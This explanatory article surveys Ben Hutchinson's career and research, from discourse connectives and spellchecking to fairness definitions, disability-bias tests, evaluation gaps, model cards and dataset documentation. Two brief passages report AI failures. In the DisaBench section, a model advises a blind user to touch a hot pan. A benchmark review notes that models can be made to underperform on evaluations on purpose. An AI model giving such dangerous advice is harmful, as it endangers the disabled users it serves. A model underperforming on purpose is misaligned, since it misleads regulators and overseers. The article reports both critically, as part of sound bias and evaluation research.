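# Ben Hutchinson: computational linguist and responsible AI researcher at Google

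## From linguistics in Sydney to responsible AI research at Google

Ben Hutchinson is an Australian computational linguist who works in Sydney as a senior researcher in responsible AI at Google Research. He received his doctorate from the University of Edinburgh in 2005 and worked on Google products for ten years before moving into research. His papers since then deal mainly with testing machine learning models for bias, documenting models and their data, and working with speakers to collect data on their languages. His number in ORCID, a registry of researchers, is 0009-0008-7137-5092, which distinguishes him from other authors of the same name. The bibliography *Ben Hutchinson* at CS Authors lists at least 39 papers under that number from 2001 to 2025, though it counts a few twice, as preprint and as published version.

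He works in natural language processing (NLP), the development of software that analyses or produces human language. Most such software now relies on a model, a mathematical function whose settings a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples, called a dataset. Often people have labelled the examples by hand, for instance by marking which online comments are abusive, and developers hold some back to test the finished model. A model picks up whatever patterns its dataset contains, including unwanted ones. "Responsible AI" is Google's name for its research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems, much of which concerns these unwanted patterns.

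### Sydney, Kyoto and Edinburgh

Hutchinson has undergraduate degrees in linguistics and mathematics, according to Google Research's staff page *Ben Hutchinson*. The University of Western Australia's *The Language Lab* lists his linguistics degree as an honours degree from the University of Sydney. He had not always planned to do a doctorate, and in the acknowledgements to his thesis, *The Automatic Acquisition of Knowledge about Discourse Connectives* (2005), he thanks several lecturers and work colleagues in Sydney for encouraging him to do one: Norman Wildberger, a mathematician; Peter Slezak, a philosopher; Chris Manning, later a leading NLP researcher at Stanford; and Dominique Estival and Cécile Pereira.

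He was publishing well before Edinburgh. *A Valency Dictionary Architecture for Machine Translation* (Baldwin, Bond and Hutchinson, 1999) presents a design for a dictionary for translating between Japanese and English. Hutchinson worked on it while visiting the laboratories of the telecommunications company NTT in Kyoto. A verb's valency is the set of participants it takes: "gather" can take a gatherer and the things gathered, or only the things gathered, as in "the students gathered". Goi-Taikei, an existing Japanese dictionary, stored each sense of a verb as a Japanese–English pair, so a Japanese verb acquired an extra sense whenever English needed a different word for it. The verb *atumeru*, "gather", had twelve such pairs. The paper proposes describing each language separately and putting the mismatches in a third dictionary that links the two. It includes no translation test. Two papers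 from 2001 concern automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text. One is about how to evaluate it, and the other is about the "ums" and false starts of ordinary talk.

### Learning what "even though" means

Hutchinson did his doctorate at Edinburgh under Alex Lascarides, who works on formal theories of how the sentences of a text connect, and Mirella Lapata, who works on statistical methods for language. His thesis, which falls somewhere between the two approaches, is about discourse connectives, words or phrases such as "because" or "even though" that signal how one statement relates to another. For example, the spill comes first in "the cleaner slipped because he spilt a bucket of water", but the slip comes first if "and" replaces "because".

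Software that summarises or paraphrases text needs such information, and in the early 2000s linguists were supplying it by hand, which was slow. Alistair Knott, in an earlier Edinburgh thesis, had listed about 350 English connectives and analysed the semantic features of just 44. Hutchinson wanted a computer to infer these features from examples of use. He relied on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Earlier researchers had found support for it among nouns and verbs. It was less obvious that it would hold for connectives, because the right choice of connective depends on what the speaker and hearer expect of the world as well as on the neighbouring words.

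To collect examples of connectives, such as "even though" in "the shop stayed open even though the power failed", Hutchinson searched the web and the British National Corpus, a large sample of British English, for matching text. Many matches were false. In "before noon", for example, "before" doesn't join two clauses as it does in "before she left". He therefore ran the sentences through a parser, software that works out grammatical structure, and kept those in which the phrase joined two clauses. *Acquiring the Meaning of Discourse Markers* (2004) reports a hand check of 500 sentences, which found that about 12% still lacked the connective in the intended use. That paper, written for the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), shares much of its content with one chapter of the thesis.

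For each sentence, the program then recorded the words of the main clause ("the shop stayed open") separately from those of the subordinate clause ("the power failed"). It also noted any other linking phrases in either clause, such as "still" or "in truth". The counts from many sentences (the median connective had 4,948) formed a profile of the words and linking phrases that appear with "even though".

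The program could now compare this profile with those of connectives whose properties linguists had already established. Hutchinson tried two methods. The nearest-neighbour method finds the single connective with the most similar profile and copies its class, so "even though" gets the class of "although" if that is its closest match. Naive Bayes, a standard statistical classifier, pools the profiles of all the connectives in each class and picks the class that makes the new connective's counts most probable.

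He tested three properties. In the table, the entry for "even though" is the linguists' answer, which the program had to recover.

| Property | What it records | "Even though" | Connectives tested | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest class | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Whether the connective always signals a contrast or a denied expectation | Negative: a power cut should have closed the shop | 43 | 67.4% | 90.7% |
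| Veridicality | Whether it implies that both statements are true | Veridical: the power did fail and the shop did stay open | 49 | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| Relation type | Whether the link is causal, temporal or merely additive | Causal | 31 | 58.1% | 93.5% |

All three results exceed 90%, but the numbers are small, and 93.5% means two mistakes in 31. Hutchinson had also tried to leave out connectives whose class was ambiguous or contentious. Naive Bayes produced the best scores only after he restricted it to the linking phrases that best predicted each property. With all the linking phrases, it got 58.1% on relation type, no better than guessing. It is unclear from the paper whether he ranked the phrases once over the whole set or again for each group of connectives held back for testing. If he ranked them only once, the best scores are somewhat too high. The nearest-neighbour method did not need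 that ranking, and with the best of the word classes he tried, it reached 83.7%, 91.8% and 87.8%. The main claim therefore looks sound, though the exact percentages are a little uncertain.

Plain word counts also worked better than the features a linguist might have picked, like tense, negation and the number of clauses. Hutchinson suggested that those features may predict only some subclasses, such as hypotheticals.

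Later chapters of the thesis move from single connectives to pairs. Hutchinson asked people to rate how similar two connectives were, and their ratings correlated significantly with the similarity of the connectives' profiles. He then predicted which connectives can replace which others, and used the predictions to extend Knott's taxonomy automatically.

A model that learns what words mean from the words around them can also learn biases. If the texts in a dataset often mention a group of people alongside violence or addiction, the model will pick up that association. Hutchinson later worked on tests for this kind of bias.

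### Appen, then ten years of Google products

Between Edinburgh and Google, Hutchinson worked at Appen, a speech and language technology company in Sydney. *TAT* (2007), by Estival, Gaustad and colleagues, describes a tool he worked on there, which predicts traits of an author from the text of an email. Dominique Estival, the first author, also appears in his thesis acknowledgements. The paper lists Hutchinson last of five authors, with a Google address in Sydney, and a footnote attributes his contribution to his time at Appen. According to Appen's *Technology Submission* (2008), the company built the tool with US government funding for intelligence and law-enforcement organisations.

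Estival and colleagues tested the tool on 8,028 emails by 1,030 speakers of Egyptian Arabic. It identified the writer's gender in 81.15% of cases, against 72.16% for always guessing "male". Arabic grammar helps, since a phrase like "I am happy" has different masculine and feminine forms. The gain was two percentage points for age and practically zero for education, because almost everyone in the sample had the same level of education. On four personality traits, the tool was 6 to 12 points more accurate than guessing but still wrong nearly half the time.

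Hutchinson's Google staff page lists Google Wave (a short-lived tool for shared messages and documents), Maps, the Knowledge Graph (a database of facts about people, places and things), Search and Social Impact among the products he worked on over ten years. The University of Western Australia describes him as a software engineer during that period. Product work leaves little public record, and his bibliography includes only one research paper from these years, on spelling.

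In *Using the Web for Language Independent Spellchecking and Autocorrection*, Whitelaw, Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) set out to build a spellchecker without a dictionary or hand-labelled errors. Their list of possible words was the ten million most frequent strings, misspellings included, in a sample of over a billion web pages. To learn how people misspell, they paired strings that differ by a letter or two, such as "recieve" and "receive", and kept a pair only if one string was at least ten times as common as the other. They then used the words on either side to help decide which of the two the writer had meant. This gave them around 100 million entries of the form "intended word, typed word, count".

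For a typed word *w*, the system scores each candidate *s* by

P(*w* | *s*) × P(*s*)^λ

The first factor is the probability that someone who meant *s* would type *w*, which the system estimates from the collected misspellings. The second is the probability of *s* given the words around it. The exponent λ sets how much weight the context gets. Its best value was 0.82 for a word on its own and 6.89 for a word with four neighbours on each side. Two further classifiers decide whether to leave the word alone, flag it or correct it. The team trained them on news articles to which it had added random typing errors.

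For the main test, 25 colleagues retyped passages of English Wikipedia without using the backspace key, and misspelled 10.8% of the words. The comparison system worked the same way but took its suggestions from GNU Aspell, an open-source spellchecker with a hand-made dictionary. Whitelaw's team counted every missed misspelling, wrong correction, misspelling flagged but left uncorrected, and false alarm as an error. Their web-based system got 3.80% of English words wrong, and the Aspell version 4.58%. In German the figures were 9.80% and 14.09%, from only five typists. The English gain came from better flagging; on corrections alone the web-based system was slightly worse, at 3.41% against 3.33%. For Arabic and Russian the team had only artificial errors to test on. The advantage was much larger in these languages, at 4.64% against 11.67% in Arabic and 3.53% against 16.75% in Russian, but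 random errors don't closely resemble real typing mistakes.

The method was an advance for languages that lack hand-made resources, but it assumes that the more common spelling is the correct one. That is safe enough for "receive", but probably less safe for a language variety whose spellings are rare on the web.

### The move into research

After the spellchecking paper, his bibliography has no entries until the end of the next decade, when many papers on fairness appear in quick succession. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018), on which Hutchinson is the sixth of nine authors, proposed short documents that state a model's intended uses and test results. By 2022, Google's speaker biography for its I/O conference listed him as a senior researcher in its Centre for Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. He also advised product teams on responsible practices,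 drawing on his own years of product work.

Several of his co-authors belonged to Google's Ethical AI team. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the model cards paper, founded the team in 2017 and led it with Timnit Gebru, the paper's last author. Mitchell also worked with Hutchinson on bias tests and on a 2019 conference tutorial about the practical difficulties of fairness in machine learning. Gebru and Mitchell left Google in 2020–21 after clashing with senior management, while Hutchinson stayed. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) connects the conflict with a paper Gebru and Mitchell had co-written criticising the kind of language model Google was building.

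Vinodkumar Prabhakaran is one of Hutchinson's most frequent co-authors. He came to Google after a postdoctoral post at Stanford, where he worked on "artificial intelligence for social good", according to Google Research's *Vinodkumar Prabhakaran*, and studied subjects including racial disparities in policing. He and Hutchinson developed tests of how a model's output shifts when one name or phrase in a sentence changes. Remi Denton, credited as Emily Denton on the early papers, worked with both of them on bias against people with disabilities, and with Hutchinson on bias in face analysis and on accountability for datasets. Andrew Smart also worked on the dataset research. He was first author of a more philosophical 2020 paper, co-written with Hutchinson and others, on why a model's record of reliable outputs is not enough to justify acting on them.

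The most recent description of his post, on a University of Western Australia page, lists him as a member of the university's Language Lab and a senior researcher in Responsible AI at Google Research. The page is undated but mentions events of late July 2025. Google's staff page places him in the Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team, but its wording matches a copy from July 2024, so it may not reflect later changes of team. His current work includes a project with the university on speech recognition for Aboriginal English, which he announced in February 2025 in *A partnership with The University of Western Australia to improve speech technology* (Hutchinson, 2025).

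His name is also on the papers for three of Google's large models from 2022. LaMDA was a family of models for conversation with up to 137 billion parameters (adjustable settings), PaLM was a larger general-purpose language model, and Parti generated images from text. Dozens of people signed the LaMDA paper alone, so being listed is weak evidence of what any one of them did. The LaMDA team spent much of its effort on safety, using examples labelled by paid workers to train the model to avoid harmful suggestions and unfair bias.

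Image generators like Parti raise a problem closer to his old subject. A sentence can leave out details that a picture has to show. "A nurse is talking to a child" doesn't specify either person's age or sex, or the room they are in, but an image of the scene has to show something. A model that always fills such gaps with the most common case in its training data will keep drawing the same sort of nurse. Hutchinson was first author, with Jason Baldridge and Prabhakaran, of *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022), which maps out these gaps and the risks of handling them badly. The abstract, on the ACL Anthology's page *Ben Hutchinson*, gives two remedies, which are to generate an image that is itself ambiguous or to generate a varied set of images. An ambiguous image is little use to someone who needs a definite one, and a varied set requires somebody to decide what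 should vary. The paper is conceptual and does not measure which remedy works better. Hutchinson had already dealt with the distinction between ambiguity and underspecification in his thesis, where he set aside connectives with two separate meanings, such as "while", but kept "when", which can leave open whether one event overlaps another or follows it.

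## Testing models for bias, and what standard tests leave out

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018), one of Hutchinson's early papers on fairness, is a history of attempts to define a fair test. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that took federal money, and people soon asked whether the tests used to select applicants broke it. Over the next twelve years, researchers in educational and employment testing proposed mathematical definitions of fairness. Hutchinson and Mitchell showed that several of these are identical to definitions that machine learning researchers proposed four decades later. The comparison works because a test resembles a simple model, with the questions as inputs and a score that is usually a weighted sum of the answers.

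Anne Cleary gave the first formal definition of test bias in 1966. She fitted one line to all students' test scores and later grades, and called the test biased for a group if the line consistently predicted grades that were too high or too low for that group. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depends on how a college uses the scores, including where it sets the pass mark. Others then proposed further definitions, and the same test can be fair under one definition and unfair under another.

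Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups take a college's entrance test. In group A, 50 would succeed at the college, and in group B, 20 would. In both groups, the college uses the test to admit 80% of those who would succeed and 20% of those who wouldn't. It therefore admits 50 people from A (40 who will succeed and 10 who won't) and 32 from B (16 who will and 16 who won't).

| Definition | What must be equal for both groups | Group A | Group B | Name in machine learning |
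|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike (1971) | Number admitted, divided by number who would succeed | 1.0 | 1.6 | None |
| Cole (1973) | Share of would-be successes who get in | 80% | 80% | Equality of opportunity |
| Linn (1973) | Share of those admitted who succeed | 80% | 50% | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick (1976) | Cole's share, and also the share of would-be failures turned away | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% | Equalized odds |

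The test is fair by Cole's definition but unfair by Linn's. A capable applicant might prefer Cole's, which gives her the same chance of admission whatever her group. A college might prefer Linn's, because it makes admitted students from either group equally likely to succeed. Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that two other definitions, Cleary's and Thorndike's, also cannot both be met unless the test predicts perfectly or the groups do equally well.

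Research on these definitions largely stopped after 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell think researchers had focused too much on finding an unambiguous definition and had lost touch with what courts, politicians and the public needed. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on one case, and the politics changed too. In 1991 Congress banned ranking job applicants only against their own ethnic group. Hutchinson and Mitchell advise machine learning researchers to state the values behind each definition and to look for the causes of unfairness, which may arise long before a model makes its decision.

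### Changing one name in a sentence

The testers' definitions require knowing each person's group and how well that person eventually did. For online comments, developers often know neither. A perturbation test avoids this problem by changing one phrase in a sentence and measuring how much the model's output changes. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell developed a version for people's names. They tested a classifier that rates each comment's toxicity, or how likely it is to be abusive, from 0 to 1. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69, though the two sentences are equally hostile.

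For the full test they took 1,000 comments from each of four collections: Reddit, a fitness forum, and Facebook comments on politicians and on other public figures. Each comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she", which they replaced with the names of controversial public figures, one at a time. If *x* is the original comment, *xₙ* the comment with name *n*, and *f* the model's score, then the effect of the name on that comment is *f*(*xₙ*) − *f*(*x*). The paper defines four measures:

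- Score sensitivity is the average of *f*(*xₙ*) − *f*(*x*) over all comments, for one name. A positive value means that the name tends to raise the score.
- Score deviation is the standard deviation of *f*(*xₙ*) across the names, averaged over comments.
- Score range is the highest *f*(*xₙ*) minus the lowest, averaged over comments.
- Label distance applies when a website treats every comment above some threshold as toxic. If *A* is the set of toxic comments before the swap and *B* the set after it, the distance is 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, averaged over names.

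On Reddit, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring names for a given comment was larger, averaging 0.10 to 0.12 across the four collections. For a second model, which scored sentiment, the average gap was 0.36 to 0.42. Sentiment scores run from −1 to +1, so on an equal scale the sentiment model's gap is less than twice the toxicity model's.

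Label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues took this to mean that roughly 10–40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. The true share may be lower, because the measure counts changes in both directions. If 20 comments are labelled toxic before the swap and 20 after it, with 16 in both groups, the distance is 8/24, or 0.33, though only 4 of the original 20 have lost the label.

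Some names should change the score, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" mean very different things. The researchers accepted this for individual sentences and relied on the pattern over many comments. They had also picked controversial people to show the method at work, so ordinary names would probably have changed the scores less.

### Phrases for disability

*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) uses swapped phrases that refer to disability. The team, with Hutchinson as first author, collected 56 phrases, such as "a deaf person" and "an insane person", and sorted them into recommended and non-recommended using guidelines from three US organisations. The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, a Google tool that publishers and online platforms used to moderate comments. It gave "I am a person"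 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03, but "I am a blind person" 0.39 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62.

The averages were far smaller. When the team replaced pronouns in 1,000 Reddit sentences, recommended phrases raised the score by 0.007 and non-recommended ones by 0.057. One likely reason is that a Reddit comment has many other words that affect the score, while "I am a person with mental illness" has almost none. The score of an already abusive comment also has little room to rise. In the earlier test on names, shifts likewise tended to be smaller when the original score was higher (a correlation of −0.48). Averaging also lets falls cancel rises, and it mixes types of disability that had a strong effect with others that had little.

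So a small average can hide a real problem for someone who writes a short, polite sentence about their own disability. The 0.057 is harder to interpret because some of the non-recommended phrases are insulting, and insults should raise a toxicity score. The recommended phrases are therefore better evidence of bias.

The team then looked at BERT, a language model that many other systems used as a first stage. They gave it sentences like "a person with depression is ___" and took its ten most likely words for the blank. They put each word into "a person is ___" and scored the resulting sentence with a sentiment model, so that the disability phrase could not affect the score. Most disability phrases produced a larger share of negative words than phrases that didn't mention disability.

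These associations probably came from the text that people write. In a public dataset of online comments, human raters had labelled 21% of the 4,889 comments that mentioned psychiatric or mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of the whole dataset. Hutchinson and colleagues compared comments that mention mental illness with comments that don't, taking equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic ones from each. "Homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were strongly over-represented in the comments that mentioned mental illness. The team did not train a model on text without such links, so these links are only a likely explanation for the bias. They also cautioned that they had studied only English and US norms, that the phrases they used for disabilities are contested, and that not everyone those phrases describe would identify as disabled.

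All these scores describe models from that time. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Other researchers have kept using the method. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, applied it to six sentiment and toxicity tools and found significant bias in all of them. With VADER, a popular sentiment tool, clinical terms such as "hearing loss" lowered a sentence's score by 0.25 on average.

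Chatbots return text instead of a score, so testers have to judge the answers. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) paired 234 ordinary questions with 2,106 versions that mention a disability and tested 21 language models on them. Another language model rated the answers for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Its rating was at least 5% lower for the disability version in 29% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for GPT-4o. The measure does not account for pairs in which the disability version got the better answer, so these rates probably overstate the difference. Tone was worse in 47–62% of pairs, but this is even weaker evidence, because random variation alone could produce a figure near half and one of the two tone measures was VADER, a sentiment-analysis tool.

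A newer test, *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), used human raters to judge how three models answered 175 prompts. The models were Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, none of which was among the strongest by then. Two raters with experience of disability judged each answer, and another rater settled disagreements. They judged 23.6% of the 525 answers harmful. Open abuse was rare, and stereotyping was the most common fault. In one answer, a blind user was told to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done, which no toxicity score would catch. Over half the prompts were attempts to provoke harm, so 23.6% is not the rate in everyday use. The rate for the ordinary-sounding prompts was 13.9%. The two raters disagreed on 27% of answers, and they agreed little more than chance would predict on whether an answer was pitying.

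### How "is this model suitable?" becomes "how accurate is it?"

Most published evaluations include no bias test. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues sampled 200 papers from leading conferences, half on language and half on images, and found no fairness analyses. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 175 used I.I.D. test data, meaning test examples drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, usually a random part of the same dataset. Only 53 used any other kind of test data, 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars or something similar.

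These habits suit researchers who want to know whether a new learning algorithm beats an old one. A developer deciding whether to release a product needs to know what will happen when people use it. Hutchinson and colleagues set out six assumptions that people must make, knowingly or not, when they use an accuracy figure to answer that question. Their example is an app that helps blind people identify the groceries in their pantries.

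In the table, *X* is the photo, *Y* is the actual product and *Ŷ* is the model's answer. Lowercase letters stand for a single case, E for an average, P for a probability, and a prime (′) for test data. The evaluator starts with Understand(Model + Ecosystem), where the ecosystem is the people and systems around the app. Each row replaces the quantity above it with an easier one.

| Assumption | What the evaluator now looks at | What the evaluator may overlook in the grocery app |
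|---|---|---|
| 1. Only consequences matter | Utility(Model + Ecosystem) | Whether blind people took part in the design |
| 2. The context can be left out | Utility(*Ŷ*, *X*, *Y*) | Whether a person can help when the model is unsure |
| 3. The input no longer matters once the model has answered | Utility(*Ŷ*, *Y*) | Whether errors fall mostly on unusual foods, and so on people with medical diets |
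| 4. Numbers can express every benefit and harm, and an average can combine them | E[Utility(*ŷ*, *y*)] | What greater independence means to the user |
| 5. All errors are equally bad | P(*ŷ* = *y*) | Whether the model confuses foods that cause dangerous allergies |
| 6. The test data resembles real use | P(*ŷ′* = *y′*) | Whether the test photos look like ones that blind people take |

Two models that each identify 95 of 100 test photos correctly both score 95%, even if one gets five pasta shapes wrong and the other mistakes peanut sauce for tomato sauce five times. The second model's errors could kill someone with a peanut allergy.

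The formulas are shorthand, since nobody can calculate Understand(Model + Ecosystem), but they help readers see which assumptions a test drops. Testing the grocery app on blurred photos drops only the sixth assumption. A perturbation test drops the third, because it compares the model's outputs on related inputs, but it still reduces the result to a few numbers.

The first assumption is the least convincing of the six. The paper links it to neglect of how developers obtained their data, what they paid their workers and how much energy training used. But low pay and energy use are also consequences, so a consequentialist would count them. The neglect comes from looking only at the direct effects of using the finished model.

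The survey also supports some parts of the chain better than others. It records which data and metrics researchers chose, which is relevant to the last few assumptions, but it can't show what they believed about ethics. It covers only published papers, so it provides little evidence about the tests that companies run before a release. The authors coded the papers themselves, dividing them by field and settling the categories through discussion. Another team might classify some test data differently, though counting error bars requires less judgement.

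Later work suggests that the problem extended beyond those conferences. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critiques of benchmarks, the shared tests that developers use to compare models. One critique examined 24 prominent language-model benchmarks and found that at most ten repeated their evaluations or reported statistical significance. The review also describes a medical model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drains used to treat them. The drains also appeared in test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

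Eriksson and colleagues point out further problems that matter more now that benchmark scores help sell models. A model may have seen the test questions in training. In 2023, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones. Developers can also make a model underperform on purpose, for instance to avoid regulation. Because their review collected only critiques, it can't show how common each fault is.

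### Governance before measurement

One response to the limits of accuracy is to list the possible social harms of AI and test for each, and several groups have drawn up such lists, or taxonomies. *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (Berman, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) is a short position paper on which Hutchinson is the last of four authors. They argue that this approach has inherent limits. Harms depend on where and how people use a system, so a general list is always incomplete and its predictions are hard to check. Whoever writes the list also decides which harms count, and that is usually someone close to the developers.

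Berman and colleagues also argue that some effects can't be compared on a common scale. Some Aboriginal and Māori communities care more about controlling their language data than about wider access to language technology. Collecting more data may make a model more accurate, but a developer can't work out from accuracy figures how much control a community should give up in return. Berman and colleagues think the community should lead such decisions. They therefore want representative bodies in place first, with the power to monitor AI systems and hold developers to account. These bodies would use taxonomies as only one source of information. Berman and Cooper (2024), in *On the limits of evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion directly from the assumptions that Hutchinson's survey identified.

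The best objection is that such bodies need measurements to do their job. A community council deciding whether to approve speech recognition for a local clinic will want to know how often it gets words wrong, and for which speakers. Regulators need measurements too, and the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

Measurement can also take account of context and include the people affected. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from the social sciences that separates debates about what a concept means from debates about how to measure it, so that people outside the laboratory can help decide what it means. Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, propose that evaluators define the context of use as carefully as the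 concept. Kim and colleagues have since taken a broadly similar approach to building a taxonomy of harms. More than 100 people with disabilities took part in their workshops, and contributors with disabilities could veto any category of harm that they did not recognise. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a doctoral thesis, goes further and treats evaluation as a form of governance, which would mean that neither evaluation nor governance has to come first.

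The objection weakens the argument from context and makes it look impractical to insist on governance before measurement. Berman and colleagues also leave practical recommendations out of their paper, so it is unclear who would choose a council's members or what would happen when they disagreed. Their point about incommensurable effects holds up better, because even a council that knew exactly how many more recordings would halve the error rate would still have to decide whether to hand them over.

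## Keeping records that make models and datasets accountable

A community council or a regulator can judge an AI system only if it knows what the system is for, how well it works for different people and where its data came from. Developers often haven't written this down. Hutchinson has worked on several proposals for what they should record, initially as one of many co-authors and later as first author on a plan for datasets.

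### Model cards

Mitchell and colleagues propose that anyone who releases a model should publish a one- or two-page card with it. The card starts with basic details, such as the developer and version, and then lists the model's intended and unsuitable uses. It next describes the factors that might change the model's performance (groups of people, types of camera, lighting), the metrics, the test data and the training data. It ends with the results, ethical considerations and caveats.

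Developers should report results separately for each group, because an average can hide a failure. Crash testers started using dummies with typical female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Results for one characteristic at a time can also mislead. In 1976 a US court rejected a claim that General Motors discriminated against Black women, on the grounds that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. A model card should therefore also report results for combinations of groups.

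One of the paper's two example cards describes a model that detects smiles in photos of celebrities. A much larger share of the smiles it reported were false among older men than in other groups. It also missed a larger share of men's real smiles than women's. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may suit an app that looks for fun moments in a photo collection, where a missed smile matters little.

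A model card depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. Mitchell and colleagues did not expect standards to prevent misleading cards any time soon, so they also recommended outside audits. They let developers keep training data confidential, too. The second example card, for Perspective API's toxicity model, describes the training data as proprietary and adds only a sentence or two about where the comments and labels came from.

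### An audit before launch

In an internal audit, a company's staff check a product against the company's stated principles before it goes on sale. Outside auditors can usually only send inputs to a finished model and look at the outputs, while employees can also inspect the training data and interview the engineers. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) divides an internal audit into five stages. Hutchinson is sixth of nine authors on both this paper and the model cards paper.

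- Scoping: the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it could harm, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
- Mapping: they find out who built which part, interview those people and begin a list of possible failures, a method they take from aerospace.
- Artifact collection: they gather the existing records, including model cards, and check them against a list. If a record is missing, they may make the product team write it.
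- Testing: they try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
- Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write the final report.

The paper applies these stages to two imaginary products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. After the audit, its makers might add more varied faces to the training data and leave the feature off unless the customer turns it on. The other product screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the company might cancel the project.

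Both products are imaginary, so the paper can't show that an audit would change a real company's decision. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that audits can become reputation management. In aviation and finance, internal audits are one part of a wider system of checks.

The artifact stage also assumes that somebody has kept records. For datasets, this was often not the case.

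### Why datasets need the records that software has

In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020), Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues set out what those records should be. Hutchinson is the first of eight authors, who include Mitchell and Denton. The paper starts from the view that a dataset is infrastructure: it supports everything built on it, and people pay attention to it mainly when it breaks.

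This neglect is self-reinforcing. Machine learning researchers win prizes for new algorithms, which they compare on a shared dataset. Everyone uses the same data, so nobody needs to explain it to win, and the people who made it get little credit. They have little reason to document it well, and the poor documentation makes their work look even less valuable. ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, dates from the late 2000s, but researchers identified some of its problems only in 2019.

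Hutchinson and colleagues then argue that making a dataset is engineering. Scientists want to know that something is true, while engineers want to know how to achieve a goal. The makers of a dataset simplify the world to suit their goal. Records of arrests, for example, are at best an imperfect stand-in for records of crimes. The makers also have to revise the data when the goal or the world changes. Programmers have the same problems with software and have developed documents for dealing with them.

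The comparison makes software development look somewhat more careful than it usually is. Raji and colleagues point out that most software teams work in fast, repeated cycles and document much less than the makers of aircraft or medical devices. Hutchinson's group borrows from the most careful kind of software development, but it also allows for repeated cycles, and a failed test can send a team back to its requirements.

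### Five documents for one dataset

Under an earlier proposal, "datasheets for datasets", dataset makers answer a set of questions for people who might use their data. Hutchinson and colleagues want records from every stage, starting before any data exists.

| Stage | Document | Who is responsible, and who else takes part | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | Requirements specification | Requirements owner; stakeholders and a reviewer | What data is needed, by whom and for which uses? |
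| Design | Design document | Design owner; domain experts and a reviewer | How will the team meet the requirements, and would an existing dataset do? |
| Implementation | Implementation diary | Implementation owner; people who collect and label the data | How did the team carry out the design, and why in that way? |
| Testing | Testing report | Data scientist; adversarial tester | Should anyone use this dataset? |
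| Maintenance | Maintenance plan | Maintainer; a funder, and people who report errors or contest entries | How will errors and out-of-date data come to light, and who will fix them? |

Suppose, to use an example that is not from the paper, that a bus company wants cameras that warn its drivers about pedestrians. It needs street photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian.

The requirements owner first asks drivers, engineers, wheelchair users and local residents what they need. The specification limits the photos to warning drivers in one city and forbids using them to identify people. It requires 20,000 photos, including 6,000 taken after dark and 1,000 showing someone with a wheelchair or walking frame. Residents want the company to blur faces, but engineers worry that blurring will make people harder to detect. The company decides to blur the faces, and the document records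 who decided and why. Hutchinson and colleagues want this step to come first because teams like to start collecting data right away, or adjust their requirements to fit data they already have.

The design owner then looks for an existing dataset. The best one contains almost no photos taken at night, so the company has a reason to make its own. The design document specifies that cameras on 40 buses will take the photos, and it defines "pedestrian". On a road safety expert's advice, the definition includes people pushing bicycles but not people riding them. The definition matters because the system may fail to warn drivers about anyone the definition leaves out.

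In the third week, the labellers disagree about people half hidden behind parked cars. The implementation owner tells them to outline only the visible part, and notes in the diary that the labellers' guesses about the hidden part varied too much. Hutchinson and colleagues compare these entries to the comments programmers leave in code. Computer logs can often show what a team did, so the diary is most useful for the reasons it records.

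The data scientist now checks the photos against each requirement. Only 640 show someone with a wheelchair or walking frame, so the dataset fails that requirement, and the company must collect more photos or limit how it uses the dataset. The adversarial tester looks for harms that nobody listed. She finds that nearly all the children are standing at school crossings, so a model might fail to detect a child elsewhere. She also finds that one bus passes the same house so often that its photos show when the owner leaves for work, even with his face blurred.

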